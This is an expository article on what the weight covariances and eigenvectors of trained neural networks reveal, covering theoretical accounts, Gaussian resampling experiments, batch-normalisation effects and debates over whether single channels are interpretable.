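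Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the relation on five-layer fully connected ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 until the training error was close to zero. At that point, the two sides of the theorem were generally more correlated than the two sides of the ansatz. However, the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. The theorem characterises the directions that a finished network can keep but does not explain how they arose.

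They also constructed a case in which the ansatz fails badly. The target is $\tau x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ with $\tau = 0.02$, and all inputs equal (1, 1, 0, 0) except about one in 100,000, which are drawn at random from a grid. At the common input, the gradient is $\tau(1,1,0,0)$, so the average gradient outer product lies almost entirely in the first two coordinates. But the coefficient of $x_3x_4$ is 50 times that of $x_1x_2$, so the network needs larger weights to compute it. With weight decay, which removes any weight the function does not require, the last two coordinates dominate $W^{\top}W$. After a million training steps, the cosine similarity between $W^{\top}W$ and the theorem's prediction was 0.994, while that between $W^{\top}W$ and the average gradient outer product was below 0.068.

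Such data are highly artificial, and in most settings the two relations give similar answers. For a family of kernel methods, Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that the two matrices are weighted sums of the same terms and differ only in how the weights measure the similarity of two training examples. In a modular arithmetic task, the two measures were nearly proportional. When the researchers used each relation to learn features for 120 tabular datasets, average accuracy was 85.2% with the theorem, 85.1% with the ansatz and 83.7% with no feature learning.

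### Without weight decay

The theorem doesn't apply to the networks of Guth and Ménard, who trained without weight decay. Without weight decay, $\kappa$ is zero, so the first line of the derivation no longer contains $W$ and the last step would divide by zero. Batch normalisation causes a separate problem. When it follows a layer, rescaling a filter leaves the network's output unchanged, so the loss gradient has no component along the filter. Nothing then balances weight decay, and only a filter of zero satisfies the condition exactly. Many standard convolutional networks use batch normalisation, and none of the published tests of the theorem include a convolutional network.

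One can avoid both difficulties by following the covariance through training instead of examining its final state. *The Reference Matters* (2026), a study of what one can infer about a fine-tuned network from its weights, gives the change in $W^{\top}W$ at each step of gradient descent. To first order in the learning rate,

$$\Delta\big(W^{\top}W\big) \approx -\eta \sum\big(\nabla_h\ell\; h^{\top} + h\,\nabla_h\ell^{\top}\big).$$

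This is the same product of loss gradient and input as in the theorem, but here it accumulates over the whole training run. The equation holds without weight decay or convergence. It is harder to use, because the gradients and inputs change as the network learns, so one has to record them during training. In networks like Guth and Ménard's, a leading eigenvector is a direction in which this sum has grown large.

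### When each eigenvector emerges

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, by Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, predicts the directions from the data before any training takes place. The theory assumes that the starting weights are very small and that the layers learn one after another. If $z$ now stands for a layer's input and $y$ for the label, measured from its average, the early growth of the weights depends mainly on two averages:

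$$\hat u = \frac1n\sum y\,z, \qquad \hat C = \frac1n\sum y\,zz^{\top}.$$

The vector $\hat u$ is again the mean of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The matrix $\hat C$ supplies the directions that the one-step theorem lacks. For two equally common classes with labels +1 and −1, $\hat C$ is half the difference between their uncentred activation covariances. A direction with variance 3 in one class and 1 in the other contributes a value of 1, while a direction with variance 10 in both contributes nothing, despite its larger variance.

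Under these assumptions, each neuron's weights evolve approximately as $e^{c\hat Ct}\,w(0)$, where $w(0)$ is their starting value and $c$ is a random number that may be positive or negative. Some neurons amplify the directions with positive eigenvalues, and others amplify the directions with negative eigenvalues. Across a wide layer, the weight covariance comes to have the eigenvectors of $\hat C$, with the largest variance along those whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value.

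The training set must be large enough to distinguish an eigenvector of $\hat C$ from chance. Let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between the $k$th direction and the label, measured on unlimited data. The direction emerges when $\rho_k$ clearly exceeds the largest chance correlation among the remaining candidates, which is at most about $r\sqrt{D/n}$ for $n$ training images, where $r$ is the typical scale of the competing features and $D$ is their effective number. The required number of images therefore grows as $r^2D/\rho_k^2$, so a direction with half the correlation needs four times as many. A spike in the weight covariance must pass a similar threshold, but the noise in that case comes from having too few filters rather than too few images.

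Dandi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with the images divided into animals and vehicles. They computed eigenvectors from subsets of different sizes and compared them with reference eigenvectors computed from 60,000 images. The overlap of each eigenvector with its reference rose steeply near the predicted subset size. But these are eigenvectors of the theory's own matrices, not of trained weights. The connection to gradient descent comes from a separate experiment. In it, the features along the eight leading singular directions of trained layers moved towards the predicted features during training. The overlap rose in clear steps when the layers were trained one at a time, but the steps were much less distinct when the layers were trained together, as in normal practice.

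Random labels are a difficult case for this theory. With unlimited data, no direction is correlated with a random label, so no eigenvector should emerge. Yet networks trained on random labels develop the usual spatial eigenvectors and have similar channel covariances in their early layers. A plausible explanation is that in a finite dataset $\hat C$ still has leading eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues come from chance correlations that are largest along the directions with the most variance. Below the threshold, the predicted eigenvectors would then depend on input statistics, much as in Chowers and Weiss's formula.

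### Frequent in the data or influential on the output

A leading eigenvector has a different meaning under each account. If patch statistics determine the directions, it is a pattern that varies a lot in the input, though not necessarily the most. Under the ansatz, it is a pattern to which the trained network's output is sensitive. In the low-degree theory, it is a pattern whose strength differs between classes by more than chance would explain.

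The convergence theorem requires both presence in the data and influence on the loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$v^{\top}W^{\top}W\,v \;\le\; \frac1\kappa\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_h\ell\cdot v)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(h\cdot v)^2\big]}\,,$$

so the weights can be strong along $v$ only if the inputs contain $v$ and the loss responds to it. But $v$ need not rank first on either count. In the artificial dataset of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, the most frequent direction and the most influential one are both (1, 1, 0, 0), and the weights point elsewhere.

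Input statistics are the best-supported explanation for the first layer, because a formula that doesn't use labels predicts the profile, and altering the statistics changes the profile as expected. The directions are still influential in the sense of the ansatz, which holds well in the first layers of AlexNet and VGG13, but a network forced to use random first-layer filters learns to do without them. In deeper layers, the activation components become poorer predictors and the labels matter more, so it is no longer safe to interpret the directions by frequency alone. To separate the influence of activation statistics from that of labels in a deep layer, one could repeat the sorted-label experiment with a component of that layer's activations and check whether the component rises among the weight eigenvectors.

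## How much of a layer its covariance captures

A covariance records only the second moments of a layer's weights, so very different layers can have the same covariance. For example, suppose a layer has two input channels, and half its neurons read only channel 1 while the other half read only channel 2. If the nonzero weights come from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2, the layer's covariance is the identity. A second layer, whose neurons all come from a single Gaussian with identity covariance, has the same covariance, but nearly all of its neurons mix the two channels.

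The difference matters once a ReLU follows. Suppose the two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). No neuron in the first layer responds to both, so the two sets of activations have a cosine of 0. In the second layer some neurons respond to both, and if the layer is wide the cosine is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. Without the ReLU, both layers would have the same cosine, because the average of $(w\cdot x)(w\cdot x')$ is $x^{\top}\Sigma x'$, which depends on the weights only through their covariance.

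### When second moments are enough

If a layer's neurons are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero, $\Sigma$ fixes the probability of every set of weights the layer could have. In a wide layer it also fixes the kernel, averaged here over neurons. With a ReLU, the kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \|z\|\,\|z'\|\;\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}, \qquad z=\Sigma^{1/2}x,\quad z'=\Sigma^{1/2}x',$$

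where $\theta$ is the angle between $z$ and $z'$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ stretches the input along each eigenvector by the square root of the eigenvalue. The rest of the formula treats all directions alike, so everything the layer has learned is in the stretching. If the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, for example, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1). They started at right angles and are now 37 degrees apart, because they differ only along the weak direction.

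### The premises of the Gaussian rainbow model

The Gaussian rainbow model extends this description to deep networks. It assumes that layers depend on one another only through the rotation that aligns their inputs, and that, given the earlier layers, the neurons of a layer are drawn independently from a Gaussian centred on zero.

The evidence for the rotation premise is that aligned covariances agree between seeds, but this agreement concerns only second moments. Guth and colleagues conjecture that the convergence of aligned activations implies the premise.

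Independence is the hardest premise to check, and Guth and colleagues did not test it separately from the Gaussian assumption. They cite two theoretical results for networks with one hidden layer. According to one, neurons in an infinitely wide layer remain independent for any finite training time. The other suggests that they do not remain independent when training continues indefinitely. The mean squared error of an average over $n$ independent neurons is proportional to $1/n$. Long training can achieve a lower error than this, which requires the neurons to compensate for one another's errors.

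Fully connected layers may also violate the rainbow model's assumptions. *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* (2026) computes the covariance between all the weights of a layer across networks trained from thousands of seeds. The matrix is striped, which suggests that weights in the same row or column of the layer share a nonzero mean. If the weights of one neuron share a mean, the rainbow model can represent it as one more covariance direction. But if all neurons share an offset on the same input, they are either not independent or not centred on zero.

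### Drawing a new network from the covariances

Guth and colleagues tested the premises together by replacing all of a network's learned convolutional weights with random draws. They used scattering networks trained on CIFAR-10, with seven hidden layers and five fixed wavelet filters per channel.

The procedure starts from a single trained network, computes the weight covariance of each layer, and records the network's activations on the training images. It then draws new first-layer weights from a Gaussian with the first layer's covariance. This layer needs no alignment, because it receives the same input as before.

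From the second layer on, the new network has its own channel coordinates. Guth and colleagues therefore ran the training images through the layers drawn so far and found the rotation $A$ that best maps the new activations onto the trained ones. They rotated the next covariance into the new coordinates, as $A^{\top}\Sigma A$, and drew weights from it. After repeating this for every layer, they either rotated the trained network's final classifier in the same way or trained a new classifier on the final activations. They measured accuracy on test images, which they had not used to find the rotations.

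The table gives the results at the largest width they tried, with the comparisons they cite.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained scattering network | 92 |
| Resampled, with a new classifier | 89 |
| Resampled, with the rotated classifier | 85 |
| ResNet-20 | 91 |
| Best fixed kernel, from an infinitely wide convolutional network | 90 |
| Most other fixed convolutional kernels | below 83 |

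Guessing would give 10% accuracy, so the covariances preserve most of what the network uses. But even with a new classifier, the error rate rises from 8% to 11%, an increase of more than a third.

Most of the fixed kernels do worse than the resampled network, which Guth and colleagues take as a sign that the learned covariances matter. But the best one reaches 90% without learning any features, so an accuracy of 89% does not by itself require learned features. These methods also differ in architecture, so a more direct control would be a scattering network of the same width, with its weights drawn from an identity covariance and only the classifier trained. The difference between its accuracy and 89% would be the contribution of the learned covariances.

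The covariance drops the left singular vectors $U$ of the weight matrix, so resampling the weights from it amounts to replacing $U$ with a matrix of Gaussian random numbers. The high accuracy after resampling means that most of $U$ can be arbitrary in these networks, as long as the later layers adjust to it.

A Gaussian matrix is only approximately orthogonal, so the new weights do not have exactly the intended covariance. If 30 directions matter, then by the Marchenko–Pastur law the variances in a resampled layer of 128 neurons range from about 0.27 to 2.2 times their intended values. The range is 0.57 to 1.54 with 512 neurons and 0.77 to 1.26 with 2,048. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from sampling error rather than from structure that the covariance misses. Replacing $U$ with a random orthogonal matrix would keep the covariance exact and separate these two causes.

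The resampling result has since motivated theoretical work. *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (2024) analyses how well a trained final layer can perform on top of random layers with structured weights. For Gaussian rainbow networks, it gives a formula for computing the covariance of the features layer by layer from the weights.

### Tests of the Gaussian assumption

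Guth and colleagues also examined the weights directly. They trained 50 of the seven-layer networks, aligned them, and averaged their covariances. They then multiplied each network's weights by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which undoes the stretching. If the model is right, the result is a table of independent numbers from a standard Gaussian.

They first projected the neurons onto single eigenvectors of the covariance. The histograms of these projections were close to bell curves in the second, fourth and sixth layers, but deviated more in the first. This is a weak test, because a projection is a sum of many weights, which tends towards a Gaussian however the individual weights are distributed. The weights in these networks started out uniformly distributed, and their distribution looked Gaussian after a single pass through the training set.

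The model fits deeper layers less well. After rescaling, 2% of the eigenvalues lay outside the Marchenko–Pastur range in the second layer, 4% in the fourth and 8% in the sixth. The researchers point out that even perfect agreement would not prove that the weights are Gaussian. The law holds for many kinds of independent weights, including the uniform weights that the networks started from. They also say that trained weights can be distinguished from Gaussian draws.

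Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, tested higher moments. They trained 1,000 small fully connected networks on handwritten digits and calculated averages of weights and of products of weights for three 10 by 10 weight matrices in each network. In networks that started from Gaussian weights, the averages of weights and of pairwise products were initially about one standard error from the values expected of independent weights. After training, they were 64 standard errors away on average.

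Hirst and Ramgoolam then fitted a Gaussian with 13 parameters, which allows a nonzero mean and correlations between weights. It predicted 39 averages of products of three and four weights to well within one standard deviation. This standard deviation measures how much single networks vary. The standard error of an average over 1,000 networks is about 32 times smaller, so the test could miss small but real departures from the Gaussian. The fit was again worse in later layers, and specific departures appeared as they widened the layers.

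Their figures are also relevant to the assumption of zero mean. The average trained weight was between 10% and 14% of a standard deviation away from zero. That offset is small for a single weight, but if hundreds of inputs share it, it could add up to a noticeable shift in one direction.

### How the weights move during training

The course of training suggests why the weights might stay close to Gaussian. Guth and colleagues followed the fourth layer of a seven-layer scattering network, which has 512 neurons, in a run without weight decay. For each eigenvector $e_r$ of the final covariance, they listed the projections of all the neurons at training time $t$:

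$$u_r(t) = \big(w_1(t)\cdot e_r,\;\dots,\;w_{512}(t)\cdot e_r\big).$$

This list is a vector with one entry per neuron. Its length measures how strongly the layer uses the direction $e_r$, and its direction describes the relative sizes and signs of the entries. If the entries for three neurons change from 0.5, −1 and 1.5 to 2, −4 and 6, the vector becomes four times as long but its direction stays the same.

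The weights of the trained layer behaved much like this. The lists grew, beginning with those for the leading eigenvectors, and turned comparatively little. When the researchers plotted neurons in the plane of two eigenvectors, the paths were almost straight lines. The weights therefore evolve approximately as

$$W(t) \approx W(0)\sum_r a_r(t)\,e_r e_r^{\top},$$

where $a_r$ is the amplification along $e_r$. Undoing the amplification nearly recovers the initial weights. Since the same matrix multiplies every neuron's starting weights, neurons that begin independent remain nearly so.

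"Comparatively little" is compatible with a fair amount of movement. Guth and colleagues describe the cosine between the initial and final lists as of order one, far above the roughly 0.04 expected for two random lists of 512 numbers. But a cosine of 0.7 would also be far above chance, even though about half of the final list's squared length would then come from a component perpendicular to the initial list.

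Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, derive a mechanism for the amplification. They consider very small starting weights and treat the surrounding layers as fixed. Each neuron has incoming weights $w_j$ and outgoing weights $\omega_j$, through which the next layer reads it. Up to a constant, gradient descent changes them according to

$$\dot w_j = M^{\top}\omega_j, \qquad \dot\omega_j = M w_j,$$

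where $M$ averages, over the training images, the label times the outer product of two vectors: the output's sensitivity to the next layer's responses, and the current layer's input. Let $v$ and $u$ be a right and left singular vector of $M$ with singular value $s$. After the growing part has come to dominate,

$$w_j(t)\cdot v \approx \tfrac12\big(w_j(0)\cdot v+\omega_j(0)\cdot u\big)\,e^{st}.$$

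The exponential is the same for all neurons, so the population stretches along $v$ and each neuron keeps its place.

But the pattern that grows is the average of two starting patterns, one from the incoming weights and one from the outgoing weights. If these are independent and equally large, the final list for $v$ has a cosine of $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, with the initial one. In this case the theory predicts that the final weights will only partly match the starting weights.

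The outgoing weights grow along $u$ with the same coefficients, so a neuron that responds strongly to $v$ also has a strong effect along $u$ in the next layer. Dandi and colleagues argue that this couples adjacent layers more closely than the rainbow model allows. If the layers were linear, however, alignment would account for the coupling. The activations would contain the same pattern across neurons as the outgoing weights, so the rotation that matches two networks' activations would also match those weights. Only the nonlinear part of the coupling can therefore violate the rotation premise.

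### Training the covariance alone

If training does little more than stretch random weights, it should be possible to freeze the random draws and learn only the stretching. Alpaydın (2026), in *HalfNet*, tried this. The weights of neuron $h$ are

$$w_h = Bz_h + \operatorname{diag}(\sigma)\,\epsilon_h,$$

where $z_h$ and $\epsilon_h$ are Gaussian draws that stay fixed. Training adjusts the matrix $B$ and the scales $\sigma$, which all neurons in the layer share, along with a scale and an offset for each neuron. The covariance is $BB^{\top}+\operatorname{diag}(\sigma^2)$, and the number of columns of $B$ limits how many directions can stand out.

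On handwritten digits, a network with 64 hidden neurons reached 95.3% accuracy with 16 columns, compared with 97.1% when all weights were trained. The CIFAR-10 network had one convolutional layer followed by a fully connected layer of 256 neurons. With 32 columns for the fully connected layer, it matched full training using about an eighth of the parameters.

Accuracy fell when Alpaydın treated the 32 convolutional filters in the same way, with eight columns. This could be because a Gaussian fits the filters poorly or because eight columns are too few for the 75 weights in each filter.

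The fully connected result is also weaker evidence for the rainbow model than it appears. Because the random draws stay fixed, training can fit $B$ to those particular draws. If the matrix of draws had as many columns as neurons, it would almost certainly be invertible, and $B$ could produce any weights. Redrawing $z_h$ and $\epsilon_h$ after training, as in the resampling experiment, would show whether the covariance is enough without the original draws.

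### Where a single Gaussian fails

Guth and colleagues consider the Gaussian model too restrictive for trained networks in general and report several cases where it fails. In narrower scattering networks, the performance gap between the resampled and trained versions is larger. They interpret this as a sign that the trained weights are no longer Gaussian, although sampling error also grows as a layer gets narrower.

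On ImageNet the approximation was inadequate for scattering networks of practical width. The suggested explanation is that harder tasks need wider networks before the model applies. This would be hard to refute with any single network, because a wider one might still succeed.

Ordinary convolutional networks present a more basic obstacle because they learn their spatial filters. Many of these filters respond to one orientation and one spatial frequency, whereas a filter drawn from a Gaussian mixes all the eigenvectors. Suppose a layer uses coarse and fine stripes in each of two orientations, giving four orthogonal patterns that it uses equally. If each filter consists of one pattern, every filter is selective. Gaussian filters with the same covariance combine the patterns with independent random coefficients, and only about 6% of them have at least 90% of their squared length in a single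 pattern.

The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the network. Gaussian draws gave ConvMixer about two thirds of the benefit of its trained filters, but its learned channel mixing can compensate for unselective filters. The scattering networks avoid the problem by fixing their spatial filters in advance, so their success does not carry over to a network like VGG-11.

### Mixtures of Gaussians

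The remedy that Guth and colleagues propose is a mixture of Gaussians, which other researchers had used to model the weights of linear recurrent networks. Each neuron first joins one of several populations at random, with probability $p_m$ for population $m$, and then draws its weights from that population's Gaussian, with mean $\mu_m$ and covariance $\Sigma_m$. The covariance of the whole layer is

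$$\Sigma = \sum_m p_m\big(\Sigma_m+\mu_m\mu_m^{\top}\big).$$

The layer whose neurons each take input from a single channel is a mixture of this kind. Each population has one direction with variance 2, but the sum is the identity, which has no leading eigenvector and so doesn't show the structure within each population.

A mixture is compatible with the rest of the theory, because the convergence theorems of Guth and colleagues do not require a Gaussian distribution and the same rotation aligns every population. Babaiee and colleagues also found eight recurring patterns in depthwise filters, which suggests that spatial filters form clusters that a mixture could represent.

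Estimating a mixture is harder. If a layer has 512 neurons and 512 input channels, four equal populations leave 128 neurons for each covariance. The ratio of dimensions to samples rises from 1 to 4, so a direction must be stronger to stand out from noise. One must also choose the number of populations and decide which neurons belong to each. Guth and colleagues proposed mixtures for future work but did not fit one. The natural test would be to repeat the resampling experiment on ImageNet with one, two and four populations.

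### The length of a filter

Even a correct model of the weights can describe something that has no effect on the network. With batch normalisation, for example, the length of a filter changes the covariance but not the function the network computes. This holds even when a ReLU comes before the normalisation, because tripling a ReLU's input triples its output, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of three.

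Two filters on a pair of neighbouring pixels are enough to show the consequences. Let one be the edge detector (2, −2) and the other the sum (1, 1). Their covariance is

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -3\\ -3 & 5\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 4 for (1, −1) and 1 for (1, 1). Now shorten the edge detector to (½, −½) and lengthen the sum to (2, 2). With batch normalisation the network computes exactly the same function, but the covariance becomes

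$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix} 4.25 & 3.75\\ 3.75 & 4.25\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 4 for (1, 1) and 0.25 for (1, −1). The leading "feature" has changed from an edge to an average.

When filters are not at right angles, rescaling them can also rotate the eigenvectors. For the filters (2, 0) and (1, 1), the leading eigenvector lies about 13 degrees from the first axis. Making the second filter four times as long moves it to 41 degrees. Alignment cannot correct this because the activations after normalisation are the same in both cases.

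A few long filters can dominate the covariance of a large layer. If 400 filters have length 1 and one has length 20, that one contributes half of the total squared weight.

The obvious correction is to scale every filter to length one before computing the covariance. Another is to divide each filter by the standard deviation of its response, as batch normalisation does. These corrections can give different results. In the example, scaling both filters to length one gives equal eigenvalues and no leading direction. If each pixel has variance 1 and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, the response of (1, −1) has variance 0.2 and that of (1, 1) has variance 3.8. Dividing each filter by its response's standard deviation then makes the edge eigenvalue 19 times the other. This second correction reflects what the next layer receives, but it favours directions along which the input varies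 little.

Unscaled covariances can still be reproducible, because filter lengths depend on training. With batch normalisation, the loss gradient is at right angles to the filter, so each step of plain gradient descent makes the filter slightly longer, and its length reflects how much it has moved. For example, a filter of length 1 that takes 100 such steps of length 0.1 ends with a squared length of 2. Two networks trained in the same way should have similar distributions of lengths, but a change in the learning rate or weight decay could alter the covariance without a corresponding change in the network's function.

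Guth and colleagues use batch normalisation in all their networks, but those in the resampling experiment also divide the mixed channels at each image location by their combined length. Lengthening one filter then weakens all the other channels, so the filters' relative lengths affect the output and only a factor common to all of them cancels. The network in which they observed the amplification lacks this step, and its growth along the leading eigenvectors could partly reflect longer filters. Repeating the measurement with every filter scaled to length one would show how much of that growth comes from a change of direction.

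## What the eigenvectors say about individual channels

Scaling every filter to length one removes the effect of filter length, but layers with very different channels can still share a covariance. Let $Q$ be any orthogonal matrix, so that $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity. Then

$$(QW)^{\top}(QW) = W^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,W = W^{\top}W .$$

Two weight matrices of the same shape have the same covariance exactly when some orthogonal matrix $Q$ turns one, $W$, into the other, $QW$. Each row of $QW$ is a mixture of the original filters, which are the rows of $W$. The covariance therefore determines a layer's filters only up to a rotation or reflection among the output channels.

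A layer with 1 by 1 grids, 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 8,192 weights, while its covariance has 2,080 independent entries. The covariance therefore lacks 6,112 of the numbers needed to specify the individual filters, about three quarters of the total.

Two pairs of filters on two inputs show the effect. The "axis layer" has the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the "diagonal layer" has the filters $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Both layers have covariance $\tfrac12 I$. The table gives their outputs after a ReLU.

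| Input | Axis layer | Diagonal layer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, √2) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The diagonal layer gives the first two inputs a channel each but outputs zero for the other two, so no later layer can distinguish them. The axis layer gives a different output for each of the four inputs. Without the ReLU, the two layers would be interchangeable, because the next layer's weights could undo the rotation.

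### Signs

Reversing the sign of one filter is a special case of $Q$. Since $(-w)(-w)^{\top} = ww^{\top}$, the covariance is the same for $w$ and $-w$. On two neighbouring pixels, after a ReLU, the filter (1, −1) responds only where the left pixel is brighter and (−1, 1) only where the right pixel is brighter, so the two channels never respond to the same patch.

Suppose one layer has two copies of the filter (1, −1), and another has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their covariances are identical, but the first layer discards every edge of the opposite sign, while the second keeps both kinds, like the paired filters in the factorised VGG. We can distinguish these two layers by their mean filter, which is (1, −1) in the first and zero in the second. But in a large layer, a mean near zero gives no information about the sign of any particular channel.

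### Filters that are not at right angles

The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are at right angles to one another (or can be chosen to be, when eigenvalues tie), but filters need not be. If two filters of length one are 60 degrees apart, the leading eigenvector lies halfway between them and the second points along their difference.

If the first filter detected cat faces and the second detected dog faces, the leading eigenvector would represent something like animal faces in general, and the other eigenvector would represent the contrast between cat and dog faces. Both are reasonable descriptions of the pair, but neither channel computes either of these features.

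Three filters of length one, 120 degrees apart in a plane, have no preferred direction at all:

$$\frac13\sum_{a=1}^{3} w_a w_a^{\top} = \frac12 I .$$

The axis layer and the diagonal layer have this same matrix, but only the three-filter layer gives each of three patterns its own channel, even though the input has only two dimensions. Given an input equal to $w_1$, the three-filter layer's responses are 1, −½ and −½, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. Likewise, $w_2$ and $w_3$ each activate only their own channel. When two patterns are present together, their channels both respond at half strength and the third stays at zero.

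Many researchers think that trained networks do this on a large scale. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. The hypothesis is one explanation for neurons that respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, which Anthropic (2023) calls polysemantic. If a layer stored 400 features in 100 channels, its covariance would have only 100 eigenvectors, too few to list the features. If the features were spread evenly, the eigenvalues would all be equal, and a test against the Marchenko–Pastur range would detect no learned directions.

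A less extreme case is a layer that contains the same pattern at many angles, as with the well-studied curve detectors. If a layer had curve detectors covering every orientation evenly, turning the grid would not change its spatial covariance. Its eigenvectors would be patterns such as a blob, a ring, or a pair of two-lobed shapes at right angles, and a curve at any one angle would be a sum of several of them.

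Higher moments can recover some of what the covariance loses. For the three filters 120 degrees apart, the average cube $\frac13\sum_a (w_a\cdot v)^3$ equals $\tfrac14\cos 3\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and the first filter. It peaks at each filter and is negative in the opposite directions, so it recovers both the directions and the signs of the filters. Comparing such averages between aligned networks could show whether the networks share more than a covariance. Sample size is again a problem, because 64 input channels give 45,760 distinct third moments and a typical layer has only a few hundred filters from which to estimate them.

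### The argument that single channels do not matter

Guth and colleagues argue that in sufficiently wide networks, the information learned in training lies in the weight covariances, not in individual neurons that converge to salient features of the data.

In the small layers above, the average over neurons of the product of the activations for inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) is ½ for the axis layer and 0 for the diagonal layer. Rotating the filters therefore changes which inputs produce similar activations. In a very wide Gaussian layer with the same covariance, the average is about 0.16, and rotating the filters hardly changes it because the neurons point in all directions both before and after the rotation.

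More generally, if the filters are independent draws from a Gaussian centred on zero, the mixed filters $QW$ are statistically indistinguishable from the originals. Among independent draws, only centred Gaussian ones have this property. The filters can't be identified from the covariance in this case, but they are no more special than any random mixture of them. A layer might instead have 100 filters, each with its own pattern at right angles to all the others. After a random rotation, each pattern would contribute on average 1% of the squared length of every filter, so no specialised channel would be left. Whether the loss of $Q$ matters depends on whether trained filters look different from random mixtures of themselves.

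According to Guth and Ménard, neurons have two roles. Together they filter certain directions of variation out of the input, and each one also provides an axis for the next layer. In this picture, the random starting weights determine a neuron's position, but later layers come to depend on that position. A network can therefore rely on particular neurons even if another network trained on the same data has no counterpart to them.

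The evidence covers a narrow range of networks, since the resampling experiment worked on CIFAR-10 but the Gaussian approximation failed on ImageNet. Guth and colleagues connect that failure to reports that some neurons in ImageNet networks specialise in recognisable things. Their scattering networks also replace the ReLU with a complex modulus (the size of a complex number) and a shortcut around it. Like a ReLU, the modulus acts on one channel at a time, but the experiment did not directly test ReLU networks, which are the source of most claims about readable channels.

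### Evidence that the channel axes are special

The ReLU is applied to each channel separately, which is a reason to expect individual channels to matter. Network Dissection, a method published by David Bau and colleagues in 2017, tests this expectation. It compares the image regions where a channel responds strongly with regions that people have labelled with a concept, such as grass or a lamp, and counts the channels that match a label. When Bau and colleagues rotated the channels at random, they found fewer matches.

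A rotation can be undone, so it loses no information, and a classifier that takes weighted sums of the channels can do equally well before and after it. The drop in detectors must therefore come from the choice of axes. Rotating the responses before the ReLU is the same as replacing $W$ with $QW$, which leaves the covariance unchanged. So one cannot predict the number of recognisable channels from the covariance.

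Praggastis and colleagues prefer singular vectors to channels, but they accept that this result makes sense given how the nonlinearity works. They also cite earlier work in which many projections of a layer's activations appeared semantically coherent. Channels may therefore be more recognisable than random directions, but not the only recognisable directions.

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014, has been the main test case for studying single channels. One of its channels became the standard example of polysemanticity because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread such examples. On this reading, the channel detects a V-shaped contour that cat faces and car fronts share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already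 Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the channel also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its response in the opposite direction.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original network, but 99% to 100% were in the retrained one. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A single neuron responded to many kinds of car in the small versions, while separate neurons responded to specific kinds in the large ones.

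This pattern could be invisible in the leading eigenvectors. Suppose a small network has one car filter $c$, and a larger one has $n$ filters $c + d_i$, where the differences $d_i$ are at right angles to $c$ and add up to zero. Then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c+d_i)(c+d_i)^{\top} = n\,cc^{\top} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_id_i^{\top},$$

so $c$ is still an eigenvector, and the leading one if the differences are small. A comparison of leading eigenvectors would report that the two networks have learned the same feature, although the larger one no longer has a general car detector.

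The two accounts also differ on the effect of width. For Guth and colleagues, the Gaussian description improves as a network widens, which makes individual neurons more interchangeable. In Cammarata's networks, extra width produced more specialised neurons. These results do not contradict each other outright, because the tasks and architectures were different. Repeating the resampling experiment on InceptionV1 networks retrained at several widths would test both accounts on the same networks. If the wider versions tolerated resampling better while their original channels became more specific, readable channels would not be necessary for what the network does.

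Channels may be readable and still miss some of what a layer represents. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers. The autoencoders' directions included curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons and that filled gaps among the known ones. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Unlike eigenvectors, the directions in a sparse autoencoder can outnumber the channels and do not have to be perpendicular, so they can describe a set of curves at closely spaced angles.

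A channel that is easy to interpret may also matter little to the network's performance. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) describes how DeepMind researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, singly and in groups. Deleting the neurons that responded to one recognisable class had little effect on performance. Networks that generalised well to new images were also less affected by deletions. These results are consistent with information being spread across many neurons, but they do not favour eigenvectors over any other set of directions.

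### Neurons in language models

Most of the 2026 work on single neurons concerns language models, where a neuron is a hidden unit in a fully connected block of a transformer and computes a number for each token (a word or piece of a word). These networks have no spatial filters, so the results apply to convolutional channels only by analogy. For both neurons and channels, the question is whether the axes supplied by the nonlinearity are better units of description than other directions.

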